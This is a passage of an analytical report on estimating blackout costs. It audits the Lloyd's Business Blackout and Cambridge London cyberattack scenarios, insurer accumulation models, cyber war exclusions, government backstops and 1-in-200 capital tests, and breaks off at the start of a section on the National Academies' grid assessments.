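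*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) describes how Anderson and colleagues used an inoperability model to estimate the cost of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. They calculated inoperability from state-level data for each day, and found it was 26 percent on the first day, 20 percent on the second and 7 percent on the third. They estimated a loss of up to $6.53 billion, including $2.12 billion from the direct disruption to electric power. *Economic consequence analysis of electric power infrastructure disruptions* (Sue Wing and Rose, 2020) gives other estimates for the same blackout, ranging from $4 billion to $10 billion.

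Economists often treat input-output results as an upper bound, because the models leave out substitution, price changes and production made up later. Sprintson and Oughton cite earlier work that found overestimates of up to 41 percent. But their own results show that the models can also give very low figures. They applied three of them to the outages after Hurricane Ian in 2022, with the same estimate of 395 GWh lost:

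| Model | Total US loss |
|---|---|
| Inoperability | $0.17 billion |
| Upstream and downstream equations combined | $0.22 billion |
| Critical input | $6.7 billion |

The critical-input model assumes that losing a given percentage of electricity demand cuts every sector by the same percentage. The other two models start from the value of the electricity that customers did not buy. The largest result is 40 times the smallest, so an input-output estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how the model represents the outage.

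### Adding substitution and recovery

A general equilibrium model lets prices and behaviour respond. Electricity becomes scarce, its price in the model rises, and businesses and households switch to other things. Prices then adjust until supply equals demand in every market. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily a buyer can switch:

% change in (electricity ÷ other inputs) = −σ × % change in electricity's relative price

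If σ is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of electricity cuts its use by about 5 percent compared with other inputs. Some models also allow for production recapture, in which firms run extra shifts after the power returns. These adjustments usually make the estimated losses smaller than those from surveys or input-output models.

Sue Wing and Rose studied a two-week outage in five counties of California's Bay Area. In their simple model, the loss in household welfare was about $1 billion without substitution and $123 million to $644 million with it. At $2 per household per hour, a typical survey value, the area's 2.2 million households alone would lose $1.5 billion. In a more detailed model, California's gross domestic product (GDP) fell by $1.25 billion.

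These results probably understate the cost of a real blackout. The models represent two weeks without power as a 4 percent cut in electricity capacity over a whole year. Most firms could cope with 4 percent less electricity, but a firm with none for two weeks may have to close. Sue Wing and Rose acknowledge that general equilibrium models may be unsuitable for brief blackouts, because markets take around six months to adjust in the way the models assume.

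### Current American tools

The free online Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator now draws on 4,156 household and 5,287 non-residential responses from 30 utility territories. It is much better grounded than its predecessor, which used surveys from 1989 to 2012. But only 7.5 percent of the households and 4 percent of the organisations contacted gave usable answers, and those with costly outages may have been more willing to reply. Separate surveys in Puerto Rico and Guam are meant to extend the tool to outages of up to 30 days there. *New Customer Damage Function Calculator Estimates Costs of an Electric Grid Outage* (Hausler, 2022) describes another free calculator, for single sites such as federal buildings.

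For outages of weeks, researchers have begun to combine surveys with regional models. The Power Outage Economics Tool covers the area around Chicago served by the utility ComEd. The team asked customers how they would cope with a long outage and used the answers to set the behaviour in a general equilibrium model. Larsen gives the losses if the whole service area goes dark:

| Duration | Lost gross output | Lost GDP | Lost household consumption |
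|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 3 days | $4.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 14 days | $8.5 billion | $17.1 billion | $16.7 billion |

Each day after the first costs a little over $1 billion of GDP, without the steep decline in daily cost that short-outage surveys might suggest. The area normally produces about $25 billion of GDP in 14 days, so the modeled loss is two thirds of normal output. As a share of annual GDP, the loss is nearly 20 times as large as in the Bay Area study, although both outages last two weeks.

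The 14-day loss of GDP is twice the loss of gross output, which is odd because GDP is normally only part of gross output. One possible reason is that firms spend more on inputs such as backup power, which lowers GDP without lowering sales. Larsen recommends testing any investment against all three measures.

Losses also depend on who loses power. If the outage covers only part of the area, neighbouring counties can gain business. The project's full report, *Power Outage Economics Tool*, finds that high-income households lose proportionately more in a one-day outage, but low-income households lose more in the longest one. Larsen suggests that richer households may be able to move away more easily.

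### Costs missed or counted twice

Delayed production is easy to mistake for lost production. In the factory example, counting all the interrupted output as lost would raise the estimated loss from $9 to at least $20 per kWh. But some production can't be made up later. A restaurant can't recover the dinners it missed, and a factory that already runs day and night has no spare shifts.

Adding household and business losses can count the same harm twice. If a bakery closes, its owner reports lost sales, and its customers may say they would pay to avoid going without bread. Gross output has a similar problem, because it counts flour once when the miller sells it and again in the price of the loaf. For the same reason, the sum of the three columns in the Chicago table is not a valid total.

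Backup generators reduce the loss, but they cost money to run and need fuel. An analyst who subtracts the electricity they supply from the unserved energy should not also use a lower value of lost load because of them, since that would count their benefit twice. Larsen warns that rented generators may be scarce in a wide outage, and that the Chicago model leaves out the cost of their pollution.

Some of the worst losses in an outage come from failures of water and communications, and the value of lost load can miss nearly all of these losses. Water supply has the lowest value in the Lloyd's table, at $0.66 per kWh. That may be a fair measure of what a water company loses, but when a city's pumps stop, its taps, toilets and fire hydrants stop working too. Without water, some businesses would have to stay closed even if their own power came back.

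Deaths do not appear in GDP either, so analysts have to add them separately. NERC counted at least 210 deaths from the Texas storm of 2021. At an illustrative $10 million per death, that adds $2.1 billion. Some people would have died in the cold even with power, so analysts have to estimate how many deaths the outage caused. Storm cost totals that include wrecked houses have the same problem, which makes them a poor guide to the cost of a cyberattack.

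### Two divisions that test a cost estimate

A reader can check most headline loss figures by dividing them separately by unserved energy and by person-days, the number of people without power multiplied by the days they go without it. The table assumes that power returned at a steady rate over two days in 2003, that each customer after Hurricane Ian represented 2.2 people, and that the five Bay Area counties have about 6 million residents. It does not adjust for inflation.

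| Estimate | Loss | Unserved energy | Loss per kWh | Loss per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region R, 14-day recovery | $84 billion | 8.4 TWh | $10 | $480 |
| 2003 blackout, inoperability model | $6.5 billion | 1.5 TWh | $4.40 | $130 |
| Hurricane Ian, critical-input model | $6.7 billion | 0.4 TWh | $17 | $310 |
| Hurricane Ian, inoperability model | $0.17 billion | 0.4 TWh | $0.42 | $8 |
| Bay Area, general equilibrium model | $1.25 billion | 1.8 TWh | $0.70 | $15 |

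Electricity costs around $0.19 per kWh, and survey estimates of the loss from an outage lasting a day or two are roughly $6 to $21 per kWh. The lower Ian estimate is only about twice the price of electricity, so it can include little beyond unsold electricity and its knock-on effects.

Region R's loss of $480 per person-day is twice American GDP, which is about $240 per person per day. For losses to average that much over two weeks, the outage would have to cause large losses besides GDP, such as spoiled stock, damaged machinery or deaths. If the headline figure counts gross output, lost production could account for more of it, because gross output in the Chicago area is normally about 1.9 times GDP.

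## Auditing the Lloyd's Business Blackout scenario

*Business Blackout* includes enough detail for outsiders to redo most of its calculations, unlike the nine-substation analysis, which FERC kept secret. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies wrote the report for Lloyd's in 2015. In the scenario, an unidentified group spends months getting malicious software into power plants in the north-eastern United States. One day in July, the software damages 50 generators in quick succession. The grid becomes unstable, other generators disconnect to protect themselves, and 15 states and Washington DC lose power. Half of the area has power again within about three days. Some places wait weeks, partly because utilities don't want to reconnect their plants until they know what damaged the others.

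The Cambridge team worked out three variants, called S1, S2 and X1:

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weeks until 90 percent of supply is back | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Outage-days | 3.78 | 8.08 | 13.83 |
| Direct loss | $60.9 billion | $130.2 billion | $222.8 billion |
| Loss of US GDP over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Insured loss | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |

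### Who loses power

The 93 million people who lose power in the scenario are the whole population of two of NERC's grid regions. One covers New York and New England, and the other stretches from New Jersey to the Midwest. Together they held 29.5 percent of Americans in 2013. Business Blackout assumes that everyone in the two regions loses power and no one outside them does. It does not calculate which parts of the regions would go dark.

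Lloyd's *Business Blackout* also assumes the size of the loss that starts the cascade. The main report puts it at 10 percent or more of generating capacity, lost suddenly at peak demand. The technical appendix, Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), gives a peak of 194,000 MW for the two regions and a threshold of 18,000 MW, or a little over 9 percent of that peak. It cites no source for the threshold and reports no power-flow run. The team did run simulations, but these varied how many generators the attackers could reach and did not model the grid's response.

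Such a threshold needs testing because a 10 percent loss could cause a modest outage or a total one. In Region R, 10 percent of demand is 5 GW. If plants producing that much suddenly stop, fast reserve covers 3 GW and automatic load shedding the other 2 GW, so about a million of the region's 25 million people lose power. But in Spain and Portugal, everyone lost power after an initial loss of about 6 percent, because the voltage ran out of control. The two American regions also belong to the much larger Eastern Interconnection, so generators as far away as Florida would help to hold up the frequency.

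In the scenario, losing 18,000 MW of generation triggers a cascade, and losing more does not widen the blackout. X1 therefore blacks out the same area as S1, even though it damages twice as many generators. This threshold also makes the result sensitive to the assumption that a tenth of the generators are vulnerable in S1 and S2. The two regions have 676 generators of more than 100 MW, so about 68 would be vulnerable, and damaging 50 of them would remove 18,000 MW if they average 360 MW each. If only 5 percent were vulnerable, the attackers could damage about 34 generators, or roughly 12,000 MW, which is too little to trigger a cascade under the scenario's rule.

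### The same generators, twice the loss

S1 and S2 damage the same number of generators, but S2 has 2.14 times as many outage-days and 2.14 times the direct loss. The direct loss per outage-day is $16.1 billion in all three variants, so the recovery curve accounts for the whole difference in direct loss between S1 and S2.

The damage to the generators explains little of that curve. Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 1* (2015), a guide for insurers, keeps the damaged plants out of service for an average of 3.5 months in S1 and 4.5 months in S2. But 90 percent of supply is back after two or three weeks, long before most repairs are finished. Something else must be delaying power for most customers, and the scenario's narrative suggests that it is the utilities' caution. Such caution would be reasonable after a cyberattack, but the team drew the recovery curves without simulating a restart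 or estimating how long an investigation would take.

Leverett, a co-author of the Lloyd's scenario, later described a method that may explain its variants. *Developing Scenarios for Managing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* (Leverett, 2016) advises companies to assume that an attack has happened and work backwards to how it could have. Where their experts disagree, they should write variants, which then "contain the quantified disagreement". If the Cambridge team did the same, the gap between S1 and S2 measures how far their experts disagreed about restoration.

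Past blackouts suggest that the disagreement could have been much wider. The table keeps the 93 million people and the cost per outage-day fixed and varies only the recovery.

| Recovery | Outage-days | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as Spain's in 2025 | 0.4 | $6 billion |
| A straight line over two days, roughly as in 2003 | 1 | $16 billion |
| S1 | 3.78 | $61 billion |
| S2 | 8.08 | $130 billion |

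### From outage-days to dollars

The two regions use 951 TWh of electricity a year, so the unserved energy in S1 is

951 × 3.78 ÷ 365 = 9.85 TWh.

The team split this energy between 16 sectors and multiplied each part by a value of lost load. The total was $60.9 billion, or about $6 per kWh. That is $173 per person per day for 93 million people over 3.78 days.

That is a high figure for a direct loss. The appendix lists the yearly output of the two regions as $4.97 trillion, or about $146 per person per day. Even without the $7.5 billion that the team assigned to households, the loss slightly exceeds everything the regions would normally produce in 3.78 days. This would imply that all work stopped and none of it was made up later, but in the scenario companies with backup generators keep working.

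Wholesale and retail trade accounts for almost a quarter of the loss but only 4 percent of the unserved energy, because the team valued each kilowatt-hour the sector lost at $37. If the true value were half that, the total would fall by about $7 billion.

The values come from an Austrian survey reported in *The value of supply security* (Reichl, Schmidthaler and Schneider, 2013), which modelled power cuts of 1 to 48 hours. Reichl and colleagues estimated lost production for businesses and asked households what they would pay to avoid a cut. They surveyed about 1,300 households and 300 businesses and other organisations, according to their slides for *The value of Energy Supply Security in Austria*. They left out long-term effects, such as companies moving away, and noted that Austrians had hardly any experience of long, widespread outages.

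In 2016, Leverett named the "Lawton damage function" as the source for the direct costs, but the Austrian values reproduce the published losses. For example, 0.387 TWh at $37.08 per kWh gives $14.35 billion for trade, which is exactly the published figure.

The attackers choose July partly because demand is high, but Business Blackout prices the outage at the year's average demand. If demand stayed at its peak of about 190 GW throughout the outage, the unserved energy in S1 would be 17.2 TWh and the direct loss about $107 billion. Business Blackout acknowledges in its appendix that the true unserved energy lies between the amounts implied by average and peak demand.

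Anyone checking these sums will find that the main report and the appendix disagree about the energy:

| Unserved energy, TWh | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At peak demand, main report | 9.9 | 36.9 | 63.1 |
| At peak demand, appendix | 18.5 | 39.5 | 67.6 |
| At average demand, main report | 7.2 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| At average demand, appendix | 9.9 | 21.0 | 36.0 |

The main report's S1 figures look like a misprint. The 9.9 belongs in the average row, and the 7.2 is probably 17.2 without its first digit. The peak figures for S2 and X1 differ because the appendix calculates them from slightly larger shares of the month than its outage-days imply. Neither problem affects the direct losses, which are calculated from the correct average figures.

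### How $61 billion becomes $243 billion

The larger number does not grow out of the smaller one. The team calculated the GDP loss separately, starting again from the outage-days. They assumed that consumption and labour productivity would fall by half wherever the power was out, and spread the effect over a quarter of a year and the whole country:

50% × 29.5% × 3.78 ÷ 91.25 = 0.61%

*Business Blackout* assumes that exports stop completely. Replacing the regions' share of the population with their 32 percent share of US GDP gives a fall of about 1.3 percent. The report also cuts market confidence by 5 percent in S1, 10 percent in S2 and 20 percent in X1, without showing how these numbers were derived.

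*Business Blackout* then fed these shocks into Oxford Economics' commercial model of the economy and added up the gap between GDP with and without the attack over five years. In the model, the economy takes more than two years to return to its normal path. The total gap of $243 billion is about a quarter of one percent of American GDP over the five years.

If national output had dropped by 0.61 percent for one quarter and then recovered, the loss would have been about $27 billion. Most of the $243 billion loss must therefore come from the other shocks and the slow recovery. Business Blackout includes no model run without the fall in confidence, so readers can't tell how much of the total depends on it.

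Including such effects can be justified, since after a month-long outage some companies might well move elsewhere and investors might stay away. But the result for S1 is about $690 per person-day, compared with $130 in the inoperability estimate for the 2003 blackout. Accepting the whole $243 billion means believing that two weeks of partial outages would hold back the national economy for years. Adding the $61 billion to that figure would also count some of the same lost production twice.

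### Thunderstorms bigger than the grid

Lloyd's describes the scenario as falling within the one-in-200 benchmark for insurers. To judge how rare such an outage would be, the team analysed 1,102 American outages from 2002 to 2014. Some of the largest entries are physically impossible:

| Storm in July 2012 | Megawatts lost | Customers without power |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 330,000 | 153,450,000 |
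| 1 July | 320,000 | 148,800,000 |
| 18 July | 181,000 | 84,165,000 |
| 18 July (another utility) | 103,000 | 480 |

The first of these storms supposedly cut off 330,000 MW in one of the two regions, even though their combined peak demand was 194,000 MW. It also supposedly cut off more customers than the whole country has.

Utilities, or whoever compiled their reports, most likely entered the number of customers in the megawatts column. In the federal records for the first two storms, the customer column reads "Unknown". The team filled such gaps by estimating customers from megawatts, and each of the first three customer counts is exactly 465 times the megawatt figure beside it. The fourth row has both numbers, and they make sense if swapped, with 103,000 customers using 480 MW.

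Other records support this reading. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Ohio Valley & Mid-Atlantic Summer Storm Situation Report # 7* (2012) listed 1,444,615 customers without power on the morning of 3 July, across all the areas it covered. The appendix lists 148.8 million customers for a single outage that was still going on that day. The same error seems to recur in the federal *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2019), which lists 133,200 under megawatts and "Unknown" under customers for a winter storm in the Carolinas. The utility filed that report because more than 50,000 customers lost power.

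These July 2012 entries make up all ten of the team's largest outages by megawatts and seven of its ten largest by energy. The 2003 blackout ranks only tenth by energy and is not among the ten largest by megawatts. The team removed nonsensical values before the analysis, but these entries remained.

The errors probably carry through to the return periods, the expected average time between outages of a given size. The team designed the variants to roughly match these periods.

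| Return period | Capacity lost | Energy lost | Matching variant, at peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 years | 334 GW | 45 TWh | S1: 18.5 TWh |
| 1 in 100 years | 382 GW | 89 TWh | S2: 39.5 TWh |
| 1 in 200 years | 431 GW | 178 TWh | X1: 67.7 TWh |

Every capacity in the table is far above the two regions' peak demand, and more than five times the 61.8 GW lost in 2003. The variants also do not match the energy column, where the energy doubles whenever the return period doubles. By that pattern, an outage as large as S1 should happen about once in 21 years.

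Without the suspect storms, the largest outage in the data by energy is one from Hurricane Ike in 2008, at 3.7 TWh. That figure is too high, because the team multiplied the full loss by all 19 days, as if nobody had got power back until the end. S1 is five times as large as even this overestimate. Correcting the data would therefore make the scenario look rarer than the team estimated, though only a new analysis could show by how much.

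The storm entries do not affect the outage-days, direct losses or GDP losses, which all start from the assumed recovery curves. Another apparent error in the appendix does not affect them either. The appendix lists 515 million customers in two regions with 93 million people. A twelfth of 515 million is 43 million, or one customer for every 2.2 people, so someone seems to have added together twelve monthly counts. This inflates the number of customer-days without power, but the team did not use customer-days to calculate any dollar losses.

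### What insurers would pay

Repairing the generators accounts for only about $0.6 billion of the $21.4 billion that insurers pay in S1. The largest item, at $6.8 billion, is lost business at large sites whose policies cover a failure of their power supply. Business Blackout assumed that the area has about 40,000 large sites, that 95 percent of them have this cover, and that insurers pay an average of $600,000 a day after a waiting period, typically 28 days.

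At that rate, $6.8 billion covers about 11,300 days of lost business, or less than a third of a day for each covered site. So nearly all the sites must get their power back before the waiting period ends or keep running on backup generators. The payout depends on the few that don't, and a small change in the last part of the recovery curve could multiply that payout. That part of the curve is also the least certain. Some of the liability claims depend on companies being without power for more than five weeks, but the published curves stop at 30 days.

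The estimate of insured losses depends as much on legal assumptions as on engineering ones. The team included fires and explosions in the scenario because many policies cover fire but do not mention cyberattacks. They assumed that the government would not declare the attack an act of terrorism or war. They also expected insurers to win certain coverage disputes, and estimated that losing them would add at least $5.5 billion to insured losses in S1. They left out claims for injuries, riots and industrial accidents, as well as claims from companies outside the United States.

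Business Blackout presents the scenario as a stress test and calls the attack "improbable but not impossible". About 30 specialists from the power industry, government, security companies and insurers helped refine it. Business Blackout also argues against more extreme versions, on the expectation that most of the damaged generators could be repaired and that differences between plants would limit how many a single attack could damage. To black out the whole country, it says, attackers would have to repeat the effort in six more regions.

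This is a fair defence of the story, but it defends the one-in-200 label less well, because the label is a claim about likelihood and is based on the faulty storm data. Lloyd's also called the attack "severe, yet plausible" when it published the report, and an insurer could easily take the two descriptions together as an estimate of the odds.

The scenario is much better at showing insurers where they are exposed, which doesn't depend on its figure of 93 million people without power being right. Following the guide in Lloyd's first appendix, an insurer takes the largest 7 percent of the generators it covers in the area, applies the stated damage and months out of service, and then works through its other policies in the same way. Two insurers that do this can compare their losses from the same event, and each may find that it has promised to pay for cyberattacks in policies that don't mention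 them.

The scenario's simple arithmetic is its most useful part for estimating the size of an outage, because readers can substitute their own assumptions. Someone who expects half as many people to lose power for half as long can divide the direct loss in S1 by four and get about $15 billion.

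## Reading insurers' models of accumulated loss

An insurer wants to know how much one event could cost it across all the policies it has sold, a total the industry calls accumulation. An insurer pays only for the losses that its own customers' policies cover, so the largest possible outage may not produce the largest total.

Ordinary insurance works because customers have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a fire that costs $100,000. It expects ten claims a year, or $1 million, and has less than one chance in 500 of receiving more than 20. Suppose instead that the risk is a blackout, with a 1 percent chance per year of costing all 1,000 shops $100,000 each. The average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a year with a blackout.

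### From an outage to a payout

For a group of similar policies, the calculation is

insured loss = N × s × c × min(L, d × max(0, T − W))

N is the number of policies, s is the share of policyholders who lose power, and c is the share whose policies cover a failure of the outside power supply. T is the length of the outage in days, and W is the waiting period before cover begins. Each policyholder loses d dollars a day, and L is the most that a policy pays.

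Take an insurer with 10,000 business customers in Region R, 60 percent of whom have the relevant cover. Each loses $50,000 for every day without power. The waiting period is three days and the limit is $400,000. If the whole region goes dark and everyone gets power back at the same moment, the results are:

| Length of blackout | Loss to all 10,000 businesses | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $0.25 billion | 0 |
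| 2 days | $1 billion | 0 |
| 4 days | $2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 8 days | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 14 days | $7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 30 days | $15 billion | $2.4 billion |

This insurer pays nothing for a two-day blackout of 25 million people. Its payments stop growing after 11 days, when every insured business reaches its coverage limit, so an 18-month blackout would cost the insurer no more than a two-week one.

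In real recoveries, some customers wait much longer for power than others, and the insurer pays for the longer outages. If 90 percent of customers get power back after two days and the rest after ten, the average outage is 2.8 days. A model that used the average would predict no claims, because 2.8 days is less than the waiting period. But the insurer would owe 600 covered businesses seven days of losses each, or $210 million in total.

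Insurers often lack the information to fill in the formula. *Regulator urges cyber insurers to check broker data flows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, wants them to check whether they can get detailed enough data on what they cover. Brokers and agents sell many of the policies, so insurers may know little about the customers' sites.

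### A British scenario

*Integrated Infrastructure* (Kelly, Leverett and colleagues, 2016), from the same Cambridge team as *Business Blackout*, describes an attack on the British distribution grid. In the scenario, a hostile state switches off substations in and around London during the winter. Engineers need about a day on average to restore each one, but the attackers keep switching off others, so power cuts move around the region for weeks.

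| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substations affected | 65 | 95 | 125 |
| People affected | 8.9 million | 11.3 million | 13.1 million |
| Length of the attack | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Total time without power | 10.5 days | 21 days | 42 days |
| Direct loss | £7.2 billion | £18.1 billion | £53.6 billion |
| Indirect loss through supply chains | £4.4 billion | £10.9 billion | £31.8 billion |
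| Lost GDP over five years | £49 billion | £129 billion | £442 billion |

Much of the range comes from disagreement about recovery time. Some experts thought engineers could clean up every affected substation within a week of understanding the attack, while others expected six weeks or more. The lowest figure assumes a fast, efficient response. Scenario X1 covers a wider area and includes some damaged transformers, though the team did not count how many.

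To estimate the lost GDP, Kelly and colleagues assumed, as in *Business Blackout*, that work and consumption fall by half wherever the power is out. In S1, that averages out to a 0.83 percent drop across the country over a quarter, worth roughly £3.5 billion. The rest of the £49 billion comes from assumed falls in trade, tourism and business confidence, and from an economy that takes two years to recover. X1 has about six times as many person-days without power as S1 but nine times the GDP loss. Kelly and colleagues argue plausibly that after a long outage companies may move to other regions and overseas investors will go elsewhere, but they chose the size of the fall in confidence themselves.

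The energy column in the results can't be right. It lists 10.3 TWh of electricity lost in S1, close to what the whole United Kingdom uses in 10.5 days, although only 14 percent of the population loses power. About 1.3 TWh would fit the scenario better. Dividing the direct loss by 10.3 TWh also gives just £0.70 per kWh, less than the team's own value for every sector except emergency services. Dividing by 1.3 TWh gives about £5.50, so the error seems to be in the energy column and not in the direct loss.

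The scenario leaves out cascading failures on the grid, which could widen the outage. But Kelly and colleagues call the attack improbable and doubt that anyone could repeat it across the country's other eight distribution regions.

The published totals are all losses to the economy, and an insurer's payouts could be very different. Under the Region R policy above, a business that suffers ten separate one-day cuts receives nothing, because no cut outlasts the three-day waiting period. If the policy adds together all the cuts from one attack, a business that loses power for a total of 10.5 days receives $375,000. Whether the policy adds cuts together matters more to the insurer than whether the attack lasts three weeks or six.

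### What insurers have been asked to test

Business Blackout II is one of the standing scenarios for which Lloyd's has firms in its market estimate their losses. Because every firm works from the same blackout, Lloyd's can add up the results to see how much the whole market would owe. Any mistake in the scenario's outage carries over into that total.

The Bank of England's recent tests have used other events. In May 2026 the PRA put 25 large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, through a simulated three-week crisis with a fall in financial markets, natural disasters and a ransomware attack on manufacturers. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that no insurer fell below its required capital and that reinsurance, the cover insurers buy from one another, reduced their losses by about 72 percent. At that rate, the insurer in Region R would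 bear $420 million of its $1.5 billion loss from an eight-day blackout.

In the cyber part of the test, insurers' estimates of their losses varied considerably and relied heavily on professional judgement, even though they all modelled the same attack. Cyber losses before reinsurance were modest, but after reinsurance they were in the same range as losses from the natural disasters, which suggests that reinsurance absorbed less of the cyber loss. Seers and Tinson (2026) report in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* that insurers have also objected to the exercise's heavy reporting demands.

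An earlier PRA exercise had found similar weaknesses. According to Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response*, insurers were unsure how likely ransomware attacks, data leaks and cloud outages were, and some of their policies were ambiguous. The Bank of England is running another test in 2026, described in *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, on the failure of a cloud provider and its effects on the financial system. These exercises are evidence of how uncertain cyber loss estimates are, but they don't estimate what a blackout would cost.

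### Exclusions

Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of infrastructure outside the customer's control, such as the power grid, because a single failure could bring claims from a whole region. If all the policies in the Region R example had this exclusion, an eight-day blackout would cost the insurer nothing, but the businesses would still lose $4 billion and bear all of it themselves. A low insured loss therefore does not mean that an outage was small.

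According to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lloyd's Business Blackout Scenario* (2015), surveys suggest that far more organisations expect their existing insurance to pay after a cyberattack than are probably covered. Policy wording has since become more explicit. In 2020, Lloyd's began requiring every policy to state whether it covers cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2022). The scenario's insured losses depended partly on policies that did not mention cyberattacks, so anyone quoting those figures now would first have to recalculate them using current wording.

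A second kind of exclusion depends on who the attacker is. In August 2022 Lloyd's ordered its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began on or after 31 March 2023. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the policies must exclude losses from war and losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function.

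A national blackout would probably meet that test, but an afternoon without power in one city probably would not. The British scenario is harder to classify, since a seventh of the population loses power in turns while the government keeps working. The exclusion is most likely to apply to the largest outages, so insured losses could fall just as economic losses become extreme.

Insurers cannot count on the exclusion, though. In both Cambridge scenarios nobody officially identifies the attackers. According to Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*, the insurer bears the burden of proof if no government has attributed the attack. An insurer that gives itself a 50 percent chance of proving its case on a $1.5 billion loss needs enough capital to pay all of it, not just the expected $750 million, because it will owe either the full amount or nothing.

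DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) explains that some firms at Lloyd's thought the rule put them at a disadvantage because competitors elsewhere did not have to follow it. Lloyd's updated its requirements in May 2024 in the bulletin *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024). Many versions of the war exclusion are now in use, according to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*. Two insurers with identical customers could therefore owe very different amounts after the same blackout.

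### The case for a government backstop

Lloyd's justified its 2022 rule by arguing that losses from such attacks could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb. Selling more policies in the same region doesn't solve this, because more customers would then claim at once. If insurers exclude these attacks, businesses have no cover for the outages that would hurt them most.

Under a backstop, the government promises to pay part of the insured loss above some threshold. Suppose it pays 80 percent of everything over $500 million. After the eight-day blackout in Region R, it would pay $800 million and the insurer $700 million. Supporters argue that this lets insurers offer cover they would otherwise refuse. Governments may end up paying after a disaster even without a backstop, and rules agreed beforehand could get money to businesses before they go bankrupt.

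The main objections to a government backstop are that taxpayers take on a risk nobody can price, and that insured businesses have less reason to buy generators or demand better security from their suppliers. Insurers could reduce the second problem by requiring backup power. Private money may also not be too scarce, because reinsurers can spread the losses from a regional blackout across investors worldwide. Whether it is depends on how large an outage could get, so the case for a backstop depends on how realistic its assumed outage is.

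The United States has had a government backstop for terrorism insurance since 2002, and a Senate committee passed a bill to reauthorise it in September 2026. The backstop applies only if the government certifies an attack as terrorism. After a cyberattack with no known culprit, businesses could wait a long time for that decision. A backstop also doesn't help businesses that have no insurance or whose policies exclude the loss.

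### What "1 in 200 years" means

British and European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a loss that has a 1 in 200 (0.5 percent) chance of being exceeded in any one year. The chance of exceeding that loss at least once is 4.9 percent over ten years and 63 percent over 200 years, so 200 years can pass without a larger loss.

To find the 1-in-200 loss, an insurer might simulate 10,000 possible years, rank them by cost, and take the 50th worst. Suppose ordinary bad years cost the insurer about $200 million and a blackout costs it $1.5 billion. If the analyst sets the annual chance of a blackout at 1 in 250, it appears in about 40 simulated years, and the 50th worst year costs $200 million. At 1 in 150, it appears in about 67, and the 50th worst year costs $1.5 billion. This small change in a probability that nobody has measured raises the required capital more than sevenfold.

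No record of cyberattacks could show which probability is right. To be 95 percent confident that the annual chance is below 1 in 200, an analyst would need about 600 years without such an event, with no change in the grid or the attackers. Hurricane estimates are uncertain too, but insurers have many past storms to learn from, and storms do not choose their targets or adapt to defences.

Official figures are similarly broad. Kelly and colleagues cite the British government's 2015 risk register, which put the annual likelihood of a widespread electricity failure between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200, or about a 5 to 40 percent chance over a decade. The range covers failures from any cause, so it cannot be used as the probability of the Cambridge scenario.

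An insurer can work backwards from its own failure to the events that would cause it, without estimating how likely they are. The Bank of England expects insurers to carry out these reverse stress tests. If the insurer in Region R has $1.2 billion available for claims, its money runs out when a region-wide blackout reaches seven days. It can then ask engineers what would have to break, or stay switched off, for the blackout to last that long.

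## Weighing the National Academies' assessments

For three reports, published in 2012, 2017 and 2021, the National Academies asked engineers how long an American blackout could last. Writers often quote the 2012 report's finding on physical attacks as if it were about hacking.

### How the committees reach their conclusions

The National Academies are private non-profit bodies chartered by Congress. For each study they appoint a committee of specialists, who review existing research, hear outside speakers and agree on findings. The National Academies' 2012 news release, *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks*, lists 18 members of the first committee, including the retired presidents of NERC and of Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric utility.

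None of the committees simulated an attack on the national grid. The first committee drew on outage records, earlier studies and its members' experience, so its conclusions are expert judgements. They deserve more weight on matters the members knew at first hand, such as how long it takes to replace a wrecked transformer, than on the effects of a coordinated attack on many sites, because no American utility had been through one.

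The three reports are also not independent of one another, because Granger Morgan, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired all three committees, and each later committee built on the earlier work. Remarks at the Academies' workshops carry less weight than committee findings. For example, according to the National Academies' summary of a 2013 workshop, losing one large generator would cut capacity by "hundreds of gigawatts", but a large generator produces about one gigawatt.

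| | 2012 report | 2017 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | terrorists who destroy equipment | any cause of a large, long outage | cyberattack, especially by foreign states |
| Area affected | "large regions" | several utilities' territories or states | no estimate |
| Recovery from a physical attack | weeks or months | "many days or weeks" | left to the earlier reports |
| Recovery from a cyberattack alone | extended outage unlikely | "unclear" | no estimate |
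| Main reason | large transformers are slow to replace | recovery depends on what the attack damages | the grid relies on more, and more connected, computers |

### What "weeks or even months" refers to

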